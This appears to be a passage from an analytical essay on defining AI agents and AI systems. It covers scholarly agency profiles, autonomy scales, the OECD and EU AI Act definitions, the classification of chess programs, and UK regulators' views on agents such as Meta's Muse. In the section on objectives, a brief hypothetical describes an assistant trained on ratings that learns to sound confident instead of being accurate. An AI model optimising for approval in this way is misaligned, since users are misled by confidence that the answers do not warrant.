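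Dung bases the chatbot's score for goal-directedness on the claim that the goal of accurate text prediction best predicts what a large language model will do. This makes the score uncertain, because if the model is playing a character, the character's goals may predict its words better. Training on ratings can also lead it to depart from likely text.

Stockfish's score for planning is harder to settle. Dung follows Butlin in holding that sensitivity to instrumental value counts only if the system has learned at least some of it, because he thinks planning contributes to agency only when it comes with flexibility. Programmers wrote Stockfish's search, so an early version with a hand-written scoring function would get no credit, though it planned many moves ahead. Later versions use a trained network to judge which positions are promising, and might get some credit for the same search. But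 Dung also says that knowing about AlphaGo's Monte Carlo simulation, a way of exploring possible continuations, is enough to know that it can plan.

This is the most serious objection to his account, because the first virtue he lists for it is neutrality about a system's origins. He can reply that he meant only neutrality between evolution and design, and that learning matters because it brings flexibility. But a hand-written search program also has a useful kind of flexibility, since it handles positions nobody has seen before. If flexibility is what matters, the definition could require it directly.

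### Profiles made for practical use

Other researchers have drawn up graded schemes because they needed to decide which products to list or how to test them. For the AI Agent Index, Casper and colleagues borrowed four properties from Chan and others instead of choosing among the existing definitions. They required a system to show a combination of these properties "to some significant degree". The properties suit an index concerned with risk because a system whose actions affect the world directly can do harm by itself, whereas a chatbot usually does harm through people who act on what it writes.

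The plain chatbot can meet the first property, since it can write a sonnet without being told how, but it does badly on direct impact. The index also left out some products that companies sell as agents, including many for customer service, and systems that could do only a narrow range of tasks, such as proposing fixes for reported software problems. It compared products with ChatGPT-4o, which could already search the web, so a later edition that used a newer chatbot might exclude products that hadn't changed. That is acceptable in an index of what is new on the market, but a definition of agency shouldn't depend on which chatbot is current.

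Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, wants a standard that the whole field could use. Bent opens with two papers from the same conference. The "agents" in one are language models that work together on medical decisions, and those in the other learn games such as hide and seek through reinforcement learning. Bent sets three minimum requirements. A system must change its environment in a lasting and measurable way, pursue goals that adapt to circumstances through multi-step plans, and keep an updated record of the environment's state between interactions. Bent then assigns qualifying systems one of three levels on each of five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence (consistent operation over time), learning and adaptation, and autonomy.

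A simple chatbot does not meet the criteria for agency, but a language model with tools may, depending on how its makers connected the tools. Bent points out that one system can meet the criteria while another with a similar architecture does not, which is a good reason not to define agents by architecture.

The line isn't always clear, however. Bent excludes static expert systems, which answer questions from fixed rules, partly because they don't learn. But learning isn't one of the three requirements, and Bent accepts a standard robot vacuum that can't improve with experience. The second requirement also rules out fixed optimisation targets. Read literally, that would exclude Stockfish, whose only objective is to win, but the vacuum's single objective, cleaning, seems just as fixed.

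### Four scales for autonomy

Bent's dimensions still need measurements. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, collect metrics and benchmarks for each of them. For navigation, they give a score that rewards both arriving and taking a short route:

SPL = (1/*N*) Σ *S*ᵢ *ℓ*ᵢ / max(*p*ᵢ, *ℓ*ᵢ)

where *N* is the number of attempts, *S*ᵢ is 1 if attempt *i* succeeded and 0 if not, *ℓ*ᵢ is the length of the shortest route, and *p*ᵢ is the length of the route taken. The object that Orseau and colleagues watched, which took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, would score 36/66, or 0.55. The formula works for anything that moves towards a known destination.

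Other metrics suit only some systems. One efficiency score adds up the tokens a system generates and the tools it calls, then divides by the number of tasks it completes. A robot vacuum generates no tokens, so the score can't measure its efficiency. This isn't a problem as long as one definition of efficiency covers both the chatbot and the vacuum, because each can then have its own test.

Autonomy is harder to judge because Lassiter and Bent list four scales for it, and the scales don't all measure the same thing. Suppose a chatbot with tools plans a month of a firm's correspondence and drafts every email, but sends nothing until a manager approves it. The placings below are one reasonable reading of where this chatbot falls on each scale.

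| What the scale is based on | Where the email assistant falls |
|---|---|
| How many tasks the system performs without oversight | Third of five levels, since it does most of the work but needs a person for the critical step |
| The system's role | Fourth of five, since it leads and the manager gives feedback |
| The user's role | Between the first and third of five, since it takes the initiative in planning but can't act without approval |
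| Whether a person must approve actions | Second of four, since it acts only after approval |

A developer could describe this assistant as highly autonomous or barely autonomous, and cite a published scale either way. Feng and others, who proposed the scale based on the user's role, argue that developers can choose a system's autonomy separately from its capability. If they are right, removing the approval step would make the assistant more autonomous without making it better at writing emails, and tests of its writing can't measure its autonomy.

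A profile therefore leaves open whether one definition can fit every architecture, and that question has to be answered for each dimension. For some dimensions, the answer is fairly easy. Efficacy, in Dung's sense, is the ability to change something without a person carrying out the change, and this means the same for a thermostat as for a chatbot. Planning has no uniform definition until the people who use the term decide whether a hand-written search counts. "Autonomy" covers at least two properties, how much a system does unaided and whether it needs permission, and each could have its own uniform definition.

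## The legal definition of an AI system in the OECD and the EU

A company can choose which scale for autonomy to cite, but not which legal definition applies to its product. In 2019 the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, agreed on a definition of an AI system. They revised it in November 2023, and the European Union's AI Act uses almost the same wording.

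### Objectives that nobody wrote down

The OECD's 2019 definition covered machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "a given set of human-defined objectives". The 2023 version replaces that phrase with "explicit or implicit objectives". It also requires that the system "infers" from its input how to generate its outputs, and adds content, such as text and images, to the list of outputs.

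The OECD attributes the change to a scientific consensus that developers may program an objective directly or leave it implicit. Its examples include a self-driving system that follows traffic rules without "knowing" that they are there to protect lives, and ChatGPT, which acquires its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly from training on people's feedback. Under a strict reading of the 2019 wording, a company could have argued that ChatGPT was not an AI system because no human had defined its objectives.

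In a later memorandum, which the OECD's *What is AI?* summarises, the organisation sorts objectives into four categories that may overlap.

| Category | Some of the OECD's examples |
|---|---|
| Explicit and human-defined | Simple classifiers, game-playing systems, planning algorithms, reinforcement learning systems |
| Implicit in rules | A driving system with a rule to stop at red lights |
| Implicit in training data | Language models trained to imitate human writing |
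| Not fully known in advance | Recommender systems that gradually learn a user's preferences from feedback |

The first category combines systems that use their objectives in different ways. A planning algorithm uses its objective to choose between plans whenever it runs, and couldn't choose without one. In reinforcement learning, the developer writes the reward into the training program, and the finished network usually runs without it. For example, the CoinRun network was trained on an explicit reward, but any objective the network had was not explicit.

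The OECD's other examples also make this placement doubtful. It counts ChatGPT's objectives as implicit, although some of them come from reinforcement learning, and it puts recommender systems trained in a similar way in the fourth category. It also puts simple classifiers and language models in different categories, although developers train both by lowering a loss they have written down. The OECD itself says language models have been given the objective to "predict the next word".

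One could defend this placement by counting the training program as part of the system, as Kenton and colleagues do when they look for agents. The reward is then explicit in the system, but so is a language model's prediction loss, which removes the main example from the third category. It would be clearer to record the training objective and the learned objective separately, and to leave the learned objective blank when nobody knows it. The confusion has little legal effect, because the definition accepts objectives of either kind.

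The OECD also holds that a system's objectives can always be traced back to a human who started its development. This helps decide who is responsible, but that person may not know what the system learned during development.

### Objectives and intended purpose in the AI Act

Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines an AI system for the European Union (EU). In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, explained the article in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the article authoritatively.

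The Commission divides the definition into seven elements. An AI system runs on a machine, has some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, has explicit or implicit objectives, infers how to generate outputs, produces outputs such as predictions or decisions, and can influence its surroundings through them. Adapting is optional, so a network with frozen weights can qualify.

The standard for autonomy is low. A system that waits for someone to type a question has enough autonomy if it then produces the answer by itself. The plain chatbot and a thermostat therefore both meet the standard, although Dung gives the chatbot no autonomy at all. At least for this element of the definition, the same criterion applies to every architecture, because the Commission says in paragraph 19 that autonomy concerns a system's ability to interact with its environment, not the choice of a technique or model architecture.

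The Commission's guidelines describe explicit objectives as goals that the developer encodes directly, such as a cumulative reward. Implicit objectives are goals that people may deduce from the system's behaviour or its underlying assumptions, and they can arise from training data or from interaction with the environment. The guidelines give no method for deducing them, even though several goals can fit the same behaviour. A court may not need a method, since the Act requires only that the system has some objective.

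The Commission separates these objectives from the system's intended purpose, which is the use its provider has in mind. In its example, the objective of a company's virtual assistant is to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help a particular department with its work. Achieving that purpose also depends on things outside the assistant, such as how the documents are formatted and how the assistant fits into the department's workflow.

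A trained system's explicit and implicit objectives may also differ. Suppose the developer trained the assistant on employees' ratings, and employees rated confident answers higher. The intended purpose would still be to help the department, and the explicit objective would be a high rating, but the assistant's behaviour might suggest an implicit objective of sounding confident. The guidelines usefully distinguish all three, but they don't explain what to do when the explicit and implicit objectives conflict.

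### Inference by a list of techniques

A thermostat would meet the autonomy and objectives criteria, so the definition relies mostly on inference to exclude ordinary software. The Commission says that "infers how to generate outputs" refers to both the system's development and its later use. It then defines this kind of inference by listing two groups of techniques. The first is machine learning, including supervised and reinforcement learning. The second is logic- and knowledge-based approaches, in which people encode facts and rules and the system draws conclusions from them. The Commission's examples of these approaches include early expert systems for medical diagnosis and "search and optimisation methods".

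The Commission also lists systems that may fall outside the definition because they have only a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output. They include programs that sort a database, systems that speed up established mathematical methods, and systems that forecast the temperature by repeating last week's average. They also include "classical heuristics", which are rules of thumb for finding a good answer when an exact one would take too long.

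Anyone applying the definition must therefore look at how the developer built the system. The Commission confirms this in paragraph 61, saying that the assessment should be based on a system's "specific architecture and functionality". This is consistent with paragraph 19, which is only about autonomy, but it means that the definition as a whole mixes uniform and architecture-specific criteria.

### Which chess programs are AI systems?

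In paragraph 48 of its guidelines, the Commission gives a chess program that uses minimax as an example of a classical heuristic. Stockfish's programmers wrote this kind of search. The table applies the guidelines to several chess programs, but only the verdict on minimax with hand-written scoring is based on the Commission's own example.

| Program | Likely verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A complete table of endings | Outside | It looks up stored results, as a database does |
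| Minimax with hand-written scoring | Outside | It applies rules that people wrote, without learning from data |
| Current Stockfish | Probably covered | Training produced the network that scores positions |
| The network of Ruoss and colleagues | Covered | It learned from labelled examples |
| Leela | Covered | It learned from games against itself |

How well a program plays doesn't affect whether it counts as an AI system. A badly trained network that loses to beginners would meet the definition, even though a hand-written program that beats every human player could fall outside it. If someone trained a network to reproduce all the hand-written program's moves, the Act would cover the network but not the program, although no behavioural criterion could distinguish them.

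The Commission's reason for excluding the minimax program is hard to find. The Commission points out that such a program needs no prior learning from data, but neither do the expert systems it counts as AI. It also lists search methods among AI techniques, and minimax is a search method. Although it includes expert systems, it elsewhere contrasts AI with "certain non-AI medical device expert systems".

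The OECD's chess example suggests the opposite conclusion. It discusses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as an AI system whose knowledge came partly from human engineers. The OECD explains that the engineers' rules allowed Deep Blue to play legal moves, but that its good moves came largely from reasoning about how the game might continue. That reasoning was a search of the kind in paragraph 48. So two almost identical definitions can classify the same program differently, depending on who interprets "infers".

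Stockfish is a less certain case than the table suggests. The Commission excludes some machine-learning models that supply "learned approximations, heuristics, or search strategies" to speed up optimisation, and a lawyer could argue that Stockfish's scoring network is one of them. The argument seems weak because the network, besides saving time, determines how the program ranks positions.

The best argument for the Commission's boundary is that a programmer who wrote a scoring rule can explain it, whereas nobody wrote the rule inside a trained network. This difference matters for a law that requires companies to control their products. It doesn't justify covering hand-written expert systems, though, and a deep search can also produce results its programmer didn't expect.

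### Do agents need a definition of their own?

The AI Act does not define an agent. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) describe this as a deliberate choice by lawmakers to regulate systems rather than architectural patterns. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are "sufficient to cover AI agents". An agent typically contains such a model and is also an AI system, so both sets of rules apply.

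This division resembles the one between a language model and its harness. Nannini and colleagues point out that one company may provide the model and another the agent, each with its own duties. They argue that an agent's legal treatment depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes and the people it affects. For example, an agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while one that answers customers' questions may only have to meet transparency rules, even if both run on the same model with much the same harness.

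The Commission answers convincingly whether the Act covers agents, but it doesn't show that the Act's requirements suit them. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet those requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. The Commission calls its own views "only preliminary". It also says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when officials designate the model as posing systemic risk, so features of agency can still affect a model's legal duties.

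Other official texts do try to define agentic AI, but Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, criticise two of them for confusing it with multi-agent systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, reserves the term for a system that coordinates other agents. A Commission report on the European market calls agentic AI "a multi-agent system". Osmond and Jego reply that a single language model can be highly agentic if it runs in a loop and can change a live database, while several models that only exchange messages may be able to do very little.

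They are right that counting models is a poor way to measure what a system can do. A rule that applied only to groups of agents would miss the single model with access to the database. But as long as no duties depend on the term, calling groups of agents "agentic AI" is mainly a confusing choice of words.

Osmond and Jego also object to the phrase "levels of autonomy". They think autonomy begins when software puts a model in a loop that carries out its requests and returns the results. A loop may be either present or absent, but what it permits can vary by degree. The email assistant that needs a manager's approval and one that sends messages freely could both run in the same kind of loop. Their own emphasis on permissions therefore seems to require degrees of autonomy too.

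Their complaint that officials describe software in human terms is also difficult to apply consistently. They reject an Australian state's statement that agents "perceive" and "plan", on the grounds that language models only predict tokens. But their own proposed definition describes a system that perceives context and plans. "Predicting tokens" describes a model's output, and doesn't settle whether the process that produces it includes planning.

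### The UK regulators look at what an agent does

In November 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the UK. According to Seers's *UK financial watchdog delivers AI warning as Meta launches adapted Muse*, it can renew car insurance, chase refunds and buy things online. Unlike the American version, it can't read users' bank balances to give them personalised financial guidance. Meta wants to connect it to UK banking services after speaking to regulators and obtaining any licences it needs.

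On the day of the launch, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial services, addressed companies planning such products in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the regulator advised technology companies to assess what their agents actually do. Giving financial advice, arranging credit and providing payment services may all require authorisation, even if a company calls itself a technology provider.

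An agent's legal position can change while its model stays the same. The Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that explains a household's spending and later begins to recommend loans. The assistant's general purpose may be unchanged, but its provider may now need permission to act as a credit broker.

The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, also starts from what a system does. In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, Malcolm (2026), a director at the Office, contrasts chatbots that mainly respond to prompts with agents that act on someone's behalf and may gain access to personal information in the process. For instance, an agent that sends invitations might look through its user's contacts, who never agreed to deal with it.

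These regulators can do much of their work without deciding what an agent is. A hand-written script that arranged loans would raise the same question about authorisation as a language model that did so. The criterion is what the system does, whatever its architecture, but it identifies a regulated activity rather than agency.

Regulators still care about how AI systems work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* quotes the FCA as expecting firms to understand "the degree of autonomy those systems have" and the controls they need. To do so, a bank might have to examine an agent's permissions, logs and model. That internal evidence helps the bank control the agent, but the rules that apply depend on what the agent does.

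### Why a legal definition may differ

Legal definitions of AI can differ from scientific ones, partly because laws need lines that officials can check and people can't easily dispute. A voting age of 18 is such a line, even though people don't all become politically mature on that birthday. The OECD (2024) says its definition is meant to state what counts as an AI system for the purposes of its own recommendation, and accepts elsewhere that particular laws may need further criteria.

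Companies need to know whether a law applies before they sell a product. If the AI Act covered only networks that plan, the makers of a system like the Sokoban network might need years of research to find out whether their network plans, and they would have a reason not to do that research. The phrase "explicit or implicit objectives" avoids this problem, because a company gains nothing by denying that its system has a goal of its own. But the phrase doesn't help an engineer who needs to know which goal the system has in order to predict its behaviour.

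A broad definition can also work in a law if later provisions narrow its effects. The Commission expects that the vast majority of AI systems will have no obligations under the Act. A researcher who used the same definition to explain behaviour would have no such provisions to distinguish a spam filter from an agent that breaks into computers.

A legal purpose doesn't justify every boundary, however. Suppose two banks reject exactly the same loan applicants, but one uses a neural network and the other uses logistic regression, a long-established statistical method that gives weights to facts such as income. Nannini and colleagues list assessments of creditworthiness among the Act's high-risk uses. But the Commission names logistic regression in its discussion of excluded systems, and suggests that many years of established use may indicate that a system is excluded. On a broad reading, only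 the bank using the neural network would have duties under the Act. The passage is about mathematical optimisation, so a court might well read it more narrowly. A narrower reading would better fit the Act's aim of protecting people's rights, because being refused a loan affects an applicant in the same way however old the method is.
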